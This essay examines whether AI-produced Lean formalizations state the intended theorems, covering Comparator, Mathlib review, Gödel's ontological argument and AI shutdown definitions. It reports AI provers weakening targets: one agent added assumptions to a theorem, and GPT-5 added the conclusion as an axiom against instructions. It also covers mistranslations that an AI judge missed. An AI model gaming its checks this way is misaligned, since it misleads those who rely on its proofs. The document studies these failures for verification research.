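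The day after the release, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, certified both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one stated in Mathlib. Fukui counts the people who wrote that statement years earlier among the proof's real referees. They wrote it before anyone had a proof, so they could not have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

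### Definitions spread over large libraries

The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, has a much longer statement. It lists the groups as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. In October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI provers, announced a Lean proof. According to the Xena post, the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

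Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This reasoning applies only to omissions. If the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on the list, it remains true when the list contains an extra group or when two groups have swapped names.

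For Guu's formalization of Moonshine, the name matters, because the theorem is about the Monster in particular. Moonshine began with a numerical coincidence. The j-invariant, a function from the study of elliptic curves, has the expansion

j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + …

The Monster can act as a group of symmetries in 196,883 dimensions, and 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. An infinite-dimensional algebraic object called V♮, a *vertex operator algebra*, explains the coincidence. It divides into finite-dimensional pieces whose dimensions are the coefficients of j − 744, and its symmetries form the Monster. Guu's theorem has three lines, which are equivalent to these:

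```lean
theorem moonshineConjecture :
    Nonempty (VOA.Aut Vnat ≃* MonsterGroup) ∧
    char Vnat = fun τ => VOA.jInvariant τ - 744
```

The second line states that the symmetry group of V♮ has the same structure as the Monster. The third states that the character of V♮, the series formed from the dimensions of its pieces, is j − 744.

Guu lists what a reader would have to look up before accepting this as the intended theorem: whether `Vnat` is V♮, whether `jInvariant` and `MonsterGroup` are the function and the group that mathematicians mean, and whether the symmetries in `VOA.Aut` leave fixed a special element called the *conformal vector*, as they are supposed to. The answers are in two repositories, one on vertex operator algebras and the other containing Axiom's work on the classification, both too large to inspect quickly.

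To join the repositories, Guu first had to update the one on vertex operator algebras, because Axiom's used newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. Both repositories contained the Griess algebra, whose symmetries also form the Monster, but they described it with different coordinates and bases. Guu had to construct a translation between the two descriptions and prove that it preserved multiplication and another operation on pairs of elements. Guu then used the translation to carry over the result about the Monster that the theorem needed.

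The finished theorem is some evidence for the definitions in it. If `MonsterGroup` were a different sporadic group and `Vnat` were right, the theorem would be false. Both could be wrong and the theorem still true only if the mistakes in the two repositories happened to match. However, Guu cautions that proving two formal objects isomorphic does not establish that they are connected in the way mathematicians intend.

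The theorem's name may also suggest too much. The conjecture that Conway and Norton made and Borcherds proved in 1992 concerns a family of functions, one for each kind of element in the Monster, and j − 744 is only one of them. A later version of the repository on vertex operator algebras includes a formal statement about the whole family, but, as Guu points out, it asserts only that suitable groups exist for these functions. Conway and Norton specified which group belongs to each kind of element.

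### Why Guu sees maintainers as the bottleneck

Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat a kernel check, but judging whether `Vnat` means the right thing requires reading the definitions. Most users cannot do that and have to trust that someone else has. Guu concludes that proofs are becoming easy to produce and that there is now a shortage of maintainers, people with the expertise and reputation to review definitions and take responsibility for them.

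Definitions need to be reviewed more than once because libraries change. When a library corrects a definition, a project that depends on it keeps the error until it adopts the new version. Its maintainers then have to check that their own theorems still mean what they meant before, even if everything compiles. Guu's own proof uses a fixed copy of the repository on vertex operator algebras, and nothing in the proof determines who will keep that copy up to date. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for unreviewed definitions that other work already depends on.

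The Riemann Hypothesis example supports Guu's argument, since certification could be so quick only because Mathlib's maintainers had looked after the definitions for years. The argument matters less for Fermat's Last Theorem, which almost any mathematician can read without help. Guu reports no wrong definition in either Moonshine repository, so the case is evidence of how much material no one has reviewed, but it doesn't show how much of that material is wrong.

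### Yang–Mills: a theorem that depends on its definition

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theories describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, explains that physicists use these theories successfully through approximations and simulations, but that no one had proved there is an exact theory to approximate.

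A theorem of this kind states that some object meets a list of conditions. Leaving out any condition makes the theorem easier to prove, so its significance depends mostly on the definition. Jaffe and Witten's official problem description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, requires a theory that satisfies general axioms for quantum field theories. The theory's basic quantities must also correspond to certain expressions in the Yang–Mills field and behave at short distances as physicists' calculations predict. Without these additional conditions, the definition would be much too loose, because even a theory of particles that never interact satisfies the general axioms. The full Millennium Prize problem also requires a "mass gap", which OpenAI's existence theorem does not provide.

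OpenAI took its proof to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who assembled a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. The written version is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Arthur Jaffe, one of the two people who had put the intended notion into words, was on the committee and so helped to judge the formal version. Another member, Michael Douglas, had used Lean that summer to state the assumptions behind a different result about Yang–Mills theory, in *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026).

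In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), a series of public statements, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported on November 3 that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones. They also compared the code with the informal treatment. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question had been whether the theorem proved was the one announced.

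They answered that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them, so OpenAI had constructed the right kind of object but proposed too lenient a test for it. Lean could not have revealed this because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is strong enough.

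The committee's statement describes neither OpenAI's formal definition nor the stronger tests. The Lean files are public, but a reader who can't assess them has to rely on the committee. 4gravitons had expected the problem to be partly social, a matter of convincing people that a particular approach works. Jaffe's agreement is good evidence that this one does, but it is the kind of evidence Guu describes, which depends on trusting other people's judgment.

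An independent attempt to state the same problem shows how easily such a definition can fail. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a repository of formal problem statements, includes a Yang–Mills statement different from the one OpenAI used. A review in September 2026 found that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its existence condition. Among other faults, the code stored the field and its curvature as separate data, although the field should determine the curvature. Until that month, the definition also contained a contradictory axiom, so nothing could satisfy it.

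The repository's definition of the spaces in the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, was so strict that no space with any points met it. The formal conjecture was therefore vacuously true, as Buzzard proved in Lean. A definition that is too loose makes it easy to prove that something exists, while one that is too strict makes it easy to prove that every instance has some property. The repository's maintainers no longer accept proofs of either statement as solutions.

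### Navier–Stokes: where the paper and the Lean code differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* summarizes OpenAI's result that a fluid that starts out smooth, under a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity is a point at which the equations no longer have a smooth solution. OpenAI published a written proof together with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues, who proved a general theorem about translating ambiguous definitions, also compared the written proof with the Lean version.

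One mismatch they found is in an estimate for the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a given smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The estimate bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of derivatives of F up to order m + 4 in the paper, but m + 5 in the Lean code.

The difference comes from how each proof makes an infinite sum finite. Both write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k:

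1. In the paper, four extra derivatives of F provide a factor of 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ for each wave.
2. Solving for φ means dividing by a number that can be small, which costs one factor of 1 + |k|.
3. This leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, any power greater than 2 gives a finite sum, so the estimate follows.

The Lean proof requires a fifth derivative and gives a fourth power instead of a third. Its estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F.

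A second mismatch concerns a bound on an integral that involves the fluid's pressure:

| | Written proof | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of F used in the estimate for φ | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Quantities in the pressure bound, apart from constants and R | B_R | A_R and B_R |
| Times covered by the pressure bound | Almost every time | Every time |

The two pressure bounds also have different proofs, and Bastounis and colleagues consider them hard to compare.

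These mismatches concern the written argument, not the truth of the theorem that Lean checked. The Lean proof is complete and uses its own estimates throughout. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Since F is smooth, it has derivatives of every order, so both estimates for φ give a finite bound. But the Lean code does not confirm the paper's estimate, so a mathematician who wanted to apply that estimate to a function with only m + 4 derivatives would have to check the written proof by hand.

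Finding such a mismatch can be quick once someone knows where to look. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about the lemma with the estimate for φ, and it identified the extra derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did not have this problem at first, because there was no written proof for the Lean code to differ from.

Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one of these papers OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary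 5.4.

### Writing the target from library definitions

People can limit how much a reader must trust by writing the target statement themselves, using only definitions already in a reviewed library. Ilin and Nugent did this for Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, so their agent's poor definitions could not change what the theorem means.

This safeguard requires the library to have the necessary definitions. One proposed contribution to the *Formal Conjectures* collection needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture. The shortage is also serious in physics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recommends PhysLean, a Lean library for physics, but jokes that defining a quantum field theory in it requires writing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for missing proofs and definitions.

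People can also make mistakes when they combine good library definitions into a target. In *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, an error in the statement of P versus NP once placed every language (in effect, every yes-or-no problem) in the class NP, which should contain only those whose "yes" answers a computer can verify quickly. The Navier–Stokes statement needed care because the flow begins at time 0, and the derivative used in the equations, as Lean handles it, is not meaningful there. The repository therefore imposes the equations only at later times.

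That problem can also be solved by proving any one of four statements, some that smooth flows always exist and others that they can break down. A target that joined the four with "or" would be worthless, because either every initial flow without an external force has a smooth solution or some such flow does not, however fluids behave. The repository includes a proof of this combined statement that uses no fluid dynamics, as a warning against using the statement as a target.

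### Fixing the target file and comparing it with the proof

An AI system that can edit the theorem statement may change it to suit the proof it can find, as Ilin's agent did by adding assumptions. Separating the statement from the proof prevents this. For example, AxiomProver, which Ono and Zhang describe in the appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields*, puts the problem in `problem.lean` and its attempted proof in `solution.lean`. Readers can concentrate on the first file to learn what the system proved.

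Comparator is a tool that checks whether the two files belong together. Following the description in the Lean Language Reference, it works like this:

1. Someone writes a trusted "challenge" file with the theorem statement and `sorry` in place of the proof, like the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem above.
2. The AI system supplies a solution file that contains a proof.
3. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
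4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. The kernel checks the exported proof again.

The comparison has to cover the definitions behind the statement as well as its wording. Otherwise, a solution could keep the line `x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n` but give `^` a new meaning that makes the theorem easy. Anthropic ran both Comparator and nanoda, an independently written proof checker, on the Fermat proof.

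Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. It would accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with `3 < n` if that was what the file contained. OpenAI's folder of Comparator challenges includes a Lean file for Lech's conjecture that states only a corollary, so passing that challenge does not confirm the paper's main result. If a theorem's statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions, as the classification of the finite simple groups does, someone has to review those definitions as part of the challenge.

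When AxiomProver receives a problem in ordinary language, it also writes the problem file. Keeping the files separate makes the translation easier for a person to find and read, but not more accurate.

### Reviewing definitions before the proof begins

In *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent translates the theorem into Lean and other agents prove it. The translating agent searches Mathlib and a computer science library for suitable definitions, and writes new ones where they have none. Once Lean accepts the translation, the agent compares it, including the full body of each new definition, with the source text. It revises the translation until both checks pass. The main theorem's statement and definitions then stay fixed while the other agents work on the proof.

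The reviewer in this process is an AI model, and it still misses many unfaithful translations. Chen and colleagues tested the system on 143 problems from theoretical computer science, using GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all of the translations compiled, but only about 57–62% were faithful, depending on the model. Stronger models might do better. The system outperformed the general-purpose coding agents they tested with the same models, so the process seems to help.

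Intermediate claims get less attention. The proving agents request a review when they are unsure about a new concept or a claim's assumptions, and otherwise rely on Lean. Before accepting a set of intermediate claims, the system requires a Lean proof that together they imply the goal. A mistranslated claim therefore cannot change the meaning of the main theorem, but it can waste effort, and it can make the Lean proof differ from the written one, as happened with Navier–Stokes.

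Freezing the definitions early prevents agents from weakening them to make their work easier, but they also can't repair errors they find. In LCS-Bench, the faulty rule for "for all" was discovered only when a later proof failed. Someone outside the proof search has to decide whether a failed proof is a reason to reopen the review.

Projects can also record what reviewers have learned. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* asks anyone who changes a statement to add a test showing that the new version is not trivially provable or refutable, and the computer reruns these tests after every update. The tests reduce the burden on maintainers that concerns Guu, at least for mistakes that someone has already thought of. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research papers, instead carries a notice that Lean has checked the proofs but people still need to verify whether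 the statements are faithful.

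## Formalizing concepts that have no agreed definition

The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could compare the Lean code with an official problem description, which one member had helped write. Someone formalizing "knowledge", "blame" or "God" has much less to work from. No library contains accepted definitions of these concepts comparable to `Nat.Prime`. Experts also disagree about particular cases, such as whether to blame a careless driver more if a child happens to run into the road.

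Many texts discuss concepts that have no agreed definition, but in most of them the writer argues for a definition instead of recording an agreed one. For example, Brun quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's claim that a person is blameworthy for an action if it shows an attitude toward others that impairs their relations with that person. If Scanlon is wrong about blame, a formal definition that matches his sentence perfectly will also be wrong.

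When a concept has no agreed definition, formalizers often leave the basic terms undefined and state axioms about them. The axioms then serve most of the purposes that definitions serve in mathematics, so readers have to study them to learn what a term means.

### Gödel's definition of a godlike being

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. The logician Kurt Gödel left one in a manuscript dated 1970. The logician Dana Scott, who had seen some of Gödel's notes, presented a slightly different version in a seminar at Princeton. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo checked Scott's version by computer and announced the result in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013).

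The argument uses the logic of possibility and necessity. A statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and possible if it is true in at least one. The only undefined notion that Gödel added is that of a *positive* property. In Lean, the definition of a godlike being could look like this:

```lean
axiom World : Type
axiom Being : Type
axiom Positive : (Being → World → Prop) → World → Prop

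def Godlike (x : Being) (w : World) : Prop :=
  ∀ φ, Positive φ w → φ x w
```

A being x is godlike in a world w if it has every property φ that is positive in w. `Positive` has a type but no definition, so these lines alone would let any collection of properties count as positive.

Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, lists the axioms of Scott's version in ordinary language. They amount to the following:

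- A1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- A2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
- A3. Being godlike is positive.
- A4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- A5. Necessary existence is positive.

The last axiom depends on two more definitions. An *essence* of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies all of x's other properties. A being *exists necessarily* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

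The proof has four steps:

1. Every positive property is one that something could have. If nothing could have a property, it would imply every other property vacuously. By A2 all properties would then be positive, which contradicts A1.
2. Being godlike is positive (A3), so there could be a godlike being.
3. All of a godlike being's properties are positive. If one were not, its negation would be positive by A1, and the being would have both. By A4 these properties are positive in every world, so any godlike being in any world has them. Being godlike is therefore an essence of a godlike being.
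4. A godlike being exists necessarily (A5). So if there is one in some possible world, it is necessary in that world that there is one. Our world is possible from the point of view of that world, so there is one here too, and by the same reasoning it is necessary here.

Step 4 assumes that possibility is symmetric, meaning that if one world is possible relative to another, the second is also possible relative to the first. Philosophers had disagreed about whether the argument needs S5, a stronger logic with further assumptions about possibility. The provers found a proof that uses only symmetry, so objections to the other assumptions of S5 don't apply to this argument.

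### The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

Gödel's 1970 definition of essence does not require a thing to have the property that counts as its essence. The property of being different from itself, which nothing can have, vacuously implies every property, so the definition makes it an essence of everything. For a being to exist necessarily, something would have to have this property, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts Gödel's axioms, which imply that necessary existence is a positive property and that, for any positive property, something could have it.

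A computer found the inconsistency in Gödel's axioms before any person reported it. As Benzmüller recounts, a program that searches for models found one for Scott's axioms but none for Gödel's, which suggested that Gödel's might be inconsistent. The theorem prover Leo-II then derived a contradiction, and the researchers needed some time to turn its output into an argument people could follow. Adams, a commentator on Gödel's notes, had already noticed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, but had not pointed out the contradiction.

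Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. Timothy Chow has called the problem a minor, fixable bug. Benzmüller replied in *Odifreddi* (2022), a mailing-list message named after the thread's subject, that as far as he knew no one had found it before. The repair does take just a few words, but anyone who relied on the manuscript's exact wording had an inconsistent argument.

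The repair also raises the question of what a formalization should be faithful to, because a faithful translation of the 1970 wording is inconsistent. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) reports that some of Gödel's earlier notes include the missing requirement, and that it is an open question whether he omitted it on purpose. Benzmüller and Scott also found a second repair, which changes "necessarily implies" so that an impossible property no longer implies everything. Both repairs make the axioms consistent, and a prover cannot determine which one Gödel would have preferred.

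Another of Gödel's phrases, "any number of summands", causes a subtler problem. It appears in a footnote extending his axiom that a combination of two positive properties is positive. Gödel used this axiom instead of assuming A3. Being godlike is the combination of all positive properties, so it is positive too. But "any number" can include zero, and the combination of no properties is a property that everything has. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, shows that this reading and A1 are enough to prove that a godlike being is possible. The proof fails if the axiom requires at least one property, and Benzmüller suspects that Gödel did not intend the footnote to be read so broadly.

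Sometimes a formalizer can avoid choosing between readings by formalizing each one. For example, "every being" might cover only the beings that exist in a given world or all possible beings. Benzmüller and Scott formalized both readings and a mixture of the two. The contradiction in Gödel's version and the main theorem of Scott's version can be derived in all three, so neither result depends on which of these readings is used.

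### If every truth is necessary

Scott's axioms also imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result known as *modal collapse*. Suppose it rained in Princeton this morning. A godlike being then has the property of existing in a world where it rained. Being godlike is an essence of that being, so being godlike necessarily implies this property. A godlike being necessarily exists, so it necessarily rained. The same reasoning applies to any true statement.

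*A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) credits the discovery of modal collapse to Sobel in 1987, long before the computer experiments. The provers confirmed it and showed that it needs no stronger logic than the main theorem does. *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) reports that it does not follow in two other versions of the argument, by Anderson and by Fitting. Modal collapse therefore depends on the particular axioms and definitions used, and not every argument of this kind leads to it.

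Philosophers disagree about whether modal collapse is a defect in Gödel's ontological argument. Many think an argument must be flawed if it implies that the world could not have been otherwise. Kovač argued in 2012 that Gödel may have intended the collapse, and Benzmüller and Scott also think he probably welcomed it. Others blame the collapse on the assumption that any condition, even one about rain in Princeton, defines a property of a being. A proof assistant can show that the argument's assumptions lead to modal collapse, but someone has to decide whether to accept that result or give up an assumption.

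Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, in *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013), offer a way to judge formalizations that suits cases like this. They look at which arguments a formalization makes valid, and propose two main criteria:

- Reliability. If an argument is valid in its formal version, people should accept the informal version as correct.
- Ambitiousness. The formal version should make valid as many as possible of the arguments that people accept.

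These criteria can be applied without an agreed definition, as long as there is some agreement about which arguments are good. Taking Scott's axioms as background makes the inference "it rained, so it had to rain" valid. Most people would reject that inference, which counts against the formalization's reliability. But Peregrin and Svoboda allow people to revise their judgments about arguments in light of a good formal theory, so someone who finds the axioms convincing enough could accept the inference.

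### What the axioms leave open about "positive"

The program Nitpick showed that Scott's axioms are consistent by finding a model with one possible world and one being. The model has only two properties. The being has one of them, which is positive, and lacks the other, which is not. The being therefore has every positive property, so it is godlike.

Nothing in the model requires this being to be wise, good or even alive. If it were a pebble, all the axioms would still be true, and being a pebble would be a positive property. The consistency proof rules out a contradiction, but it also shows that the axioms do not limit "godlike" to what a believer would call God.

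The mathematical structure of the positive properties helps explain why. In all the consistent versions that Benzmüller and Scott studied, these properties form an *ultrafilter*. Roughly, this means that for every property, the collection contains either that property or its negation, but not both. It also contains everything its members imply and all combinations of its members. The complete list of any single object's properties is an ultrafilter, so one would have to add something about value to distinguish a perfect being's properties from a pebble's. *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse* (Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller, 2026) traces Gödel's approach to Leibniz, who conceived of God as absolutely infinite. This background explains why Gödel chose the word "positive", but is not part of the axioms.

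Benzmüller and Scott also tried defining an evil being as one with every property that is *not* positive. A1 and A2 imply that no such being can exist, because it would have to be different from itself. But if someone states all the axioms for negative properties instead, the same proof shows that an evil being necessarily exists. Benzmüller and Scott observe that its properties are identical to those of Gödel's godlike being. A proof assistant treats `Godlike` and `Evil` as interchangeable names, just as Lean would accept any other name for `IsPrime`.

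Before the study with Scott, Benzmüller had used the provers to look for a simpler argument and had arrived at one with three axioms:

- Being different from itself is not positive.
- If everything that has a positive property also has another property, that one is positive too.
- Being godlike is positive.

Suppose that nothing had a certain positive property. Then everything with that property would, vacuously, also be different from itself, so being different from itself would be positive, which contradicts the first axiom. Therefore every positive property belongs to something, and in particular something is godlike. This version avoids modal collapse. It is also short enough to show how much the argument depends on the word "positive". By the first two axioms, a property can be positive only if something has it, so anyone who doubts that God exists should also doubt the third axiom,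 however natural it sounds.

AI systems have now helped translate much of this work into Lean. Benzmüller's Lean version covers 30 files from the study with Scott, and the AI model Claude helped write its proofs. A program compared 548 statements with the originals in the proof assistant Isabelle and found that all matched. No program could compare either version with Gödel's idea of God, and Benzmüller presents the Lean version as a re-implementation, not a new philosophical analysis. The 2025 study treats the adequacy of Gödel's axioms as an open question.

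### Logic problems with no library to draw on

Experts spent years on the files on Gödel's argument. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested what AI models do when they have to invent the vocabulary and axioms themselves. They gave 303 logic problems from two existing benchmarks to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has a few premises in English and a conclusion, and the model must determine whether the premises imply the conclusion, contradict it, or do neither.

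The models had to declare every term they needed, state the premises as axioms and prove the conclusion or its negation in Lean. A model that can't prove the conclusion can add an axiom that makes it provable, and Lean will accept the proof. Kim and colleagues call it gaming when an unfaithful formalization allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intended this.

When a model wrote the axioms and the proof together, Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of its outputs, depending on the model and the instructions. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming. When the models could choose an answer and gave a definite one, it was correct 94% to 98% of the time. In other runs, the instructions specified which answer to prove, and the models often reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

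Across these runs, 124 accepted proofs led to a wrong definite answer. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the formalization faithful in 95 cases and unfaithful in 29. The most common fault, in 11 cases, was adding common knowledge that the premises did not state. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough seems to have made unfaithful formalizations more common. They accounted for 17 of the 49 wrong answers with the hint, compared with 12 of the 75 without it.

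Some problems were themselves flawed. In one, the premises include both that James works in the lab and that he does not, so any statement follows from a faithful formalization.

Kim and colleagues also split the task in two. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then had to prove the theorem without changing them. The two models failed in different ways:

- GPT-5 added new axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite its instructions. Of the 105 cases that the researchers analyzed, 59 added the conclusion itself as an axiom. This tended to happen after earlier attempts at a proof had failed.
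- DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors were mostly in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises.

A program can easily detect the first kind by comparing the two versions of the file, but this comparison does not reveal the second kind. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included a statement that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, the answer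 was correct, and the AI judge did not detect the error.

In another problem, "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned this interpretation in its reasoning too, and again the judge overlooked it.

The finding of no systematic gaming therefore applies only to errors that the researchers could detect. When they checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six unfaithful formalizations that the judge had missed. Both models are also well behind the current best. Kim and colleagues looked for errors mainly where an answer was wrong, which they could do only because every problem came with a correct answer. This is a more basic problem for philosophy, where questions such as whether a godlike being exists have no agreed answer.

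### The paradox of adequate formalization

Dutilh Novaes and Reck, who compared Carnap's requirements for an explication with Tarski's, argue that departing from the informal notion can be the point of formalizing it. A formal concept has to be similar enough to the informal one to be about the same thing. But it should also reveal something that the informal concept did not, and they argue that this requires the two to differ. They call this tension the *paradox of adequate formalization*.

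It comes from an older puzzle, which the philosopher C. H. Langford named the paradox of analysis in 1942. A correct analysis of a concept seems to have to be identical to the concept, so it tells us nothing new, while an analysis that tells us something new must differ from the concept and therefore seems incorrect. Carnap avoided this by requiring only that the new concept be similar to the old one, alongside his other three requirements, and accepting some difference to make the concept more useful.

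Dutilh Novaes and Reck give the history of logic as an example. Aristotle defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. This definition excluded arguments by analogy and from examples, which were common in the debates he was studying. The formal system he then built is narrower still, because it covers only arguments made of sentences such as "All A are B" and "Some A are not B". Each step excluded some of what people had counted as argument, but the narrowing made it possible to work out systematically which forms of argument are valid.

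Despite this tension, a formal concept can teach people something without departing from the informal one. Defining a prime as a number with exactly two divisors doesn't change which numbers are prime, but it leads to theorems that would be hard to guess from the informal idea. If Kovač is right that Gödel intended modal collapse, Scott's axioms taught philosophers something by following Gödel's view closely. Because novelty can come from a definition's consequences as well as from a change of meaning, a surprising theorem doesn't by itself show whether the definition has departed from the informal notion.

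When a formal definition departs from the ordinary concept, one can sometimes measure whether it is an improvement. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a simple formula for deciding from the results of a personality test whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic. It ignores much of what clinicians consider relevant, but it is right in 70% of cases, while expert judgment is right in 55% to 67%. They do not claim that the formula is an explication, but it shows how an exact replacement can be better despite being less similar to what it replaces. The comparison is possible because there is a diagnosis to check against, whereas no similar test could show that Gödel's "positive" is better than the ordinary word.

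### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method in 1963. He argued that philosophical problems arise from the concepts people ordinarily use, so replacing such a concept with an exact scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the problem. If people are puzzled about whether anyone deserves blame, defining "blame" as a score on a questionnaire and proving theorems about the score does not help them.

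Carnap replied that replacing the concept was the aim. The new concept can serve the same purposes as the old one without creating the same puzzles. People can go on using the old concept elsewhere, as fishmongers do with "fish". Carnap also conceded that Strawson's way of studying ordinary language could be useful in the first step, clarifying the concept to be replaced.

The reply works only if the purposes are the same, and, as Dutilh Novaes and Reck point out, this requires knowing the original purposes. This is easy for "fish", since zoologists wanted a concept for stating general laws about animals, but harder for Gödel's argument. One purpose of the word "necessary" is to distinguish truths like "2 + 2 = 4" from truths like "it rained this morning". The word can't do this in a theory with modal collapse, so Strawson's objection seems justified there. But someone who wants to know which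 assumptions lead to a necessary being can find out from Scott's axioms, whether or not "godlike" means what religious people mean by "God". Benzmüller and Scott call Gödel's notion a very abstract counterpart to the God of most religions.

### Distinguishing a revision from a mistranslation

If departing from an informal concept can improve it, a mismatch does not by itself show that a formal definition is bad. A reader also cannot tell from the code whether the mismatch was deliberate. Someone who revises a concept deliberately can explain what the old concept covered, where the new one differs and what the change is meant to gain. A mistranslation comes with no such explanation, because its author either did not notice the difference or did not tell the reader.

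| Change | Did the author declare it? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Zoologists exclude whales from "fish" | Yes | It allows more general laws |
| Scott assumes that being godlike is positive instead of deriving it | Yes | It is simpler and enough for the proof |
| Anderson and Fitting revise Gödel's argument | Yes | It avoids modal collapse |
| DeepSeek-R1 turns "a design by Max" into one that Max adores | Only in its reasoning | None |
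| GPT-5 adds the conclusion as an axiom | Sometimes, by answering "uncertain" | None |

Scott and GPT-5 each assumed a statement they were supposed to derive. But Scott listed his as an axiom, and Benzmüller and Scott show how it follows from Gödel's original one, so a critic can reject it or ask for the derivation. GPT-5 had been told not to change the axioms, and a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know that the proof assumed its conclusion.

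The example of Max shows that a declaration has to be where readers will see it. DeepSeek-R1's interpretation appeared only in a long record of its reasoning, with no argument that "adores" would serve any purpose better than "made". A comment next to the definition would have alerted readers, who would probably have rejected the change at once.

This test can misjudge individual cases. Scott added the missing requirement to the definition of essence because it seemed natural, and nobody knew the best reason for it until decades later. An author can also declare a bad revision and argue for it badly, or make a mistake and invent a justification afterwards. Declaring a change does not show that it is good, but it lets critics ask whether the promised gain is real and whether it justifies what the concept loses. A proof assistant can check whether a revision achieves some gains, such as avoiding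 modal collapse.

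## Using formal checks to review an AI system's conceptual work

Researchers want people to be able to switch off a misbehaving AI system, but they disagree about what the system must do to make this possible. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares several proposals. Elliott Thornley proposes that the system should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues, in an older list, also require the system to repair a broken button. No textbook or library settles which proposal is right.

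Suppose a research team asks an AI system to define accepting shutdown, and it proposes: "A policy accepts shutdown if, in every history it can produce, pressing the button is followed by switching off." A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. A history is a step-by-step record of one way events could unfold under the policy, including what people do. This definition is invented, but researchers have met most of its problems in real work.

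### Writing the definition in Lean

One way to write the definition is:

```lean
structure Step where
  pressed : Prop
  off : Prop

def History := ℕ → Step

def AcceptsShutdown (produces : History → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ h, produces h → ∀ t, (h t).pressed → ∃ s, t < s ∧ (h s).off
```

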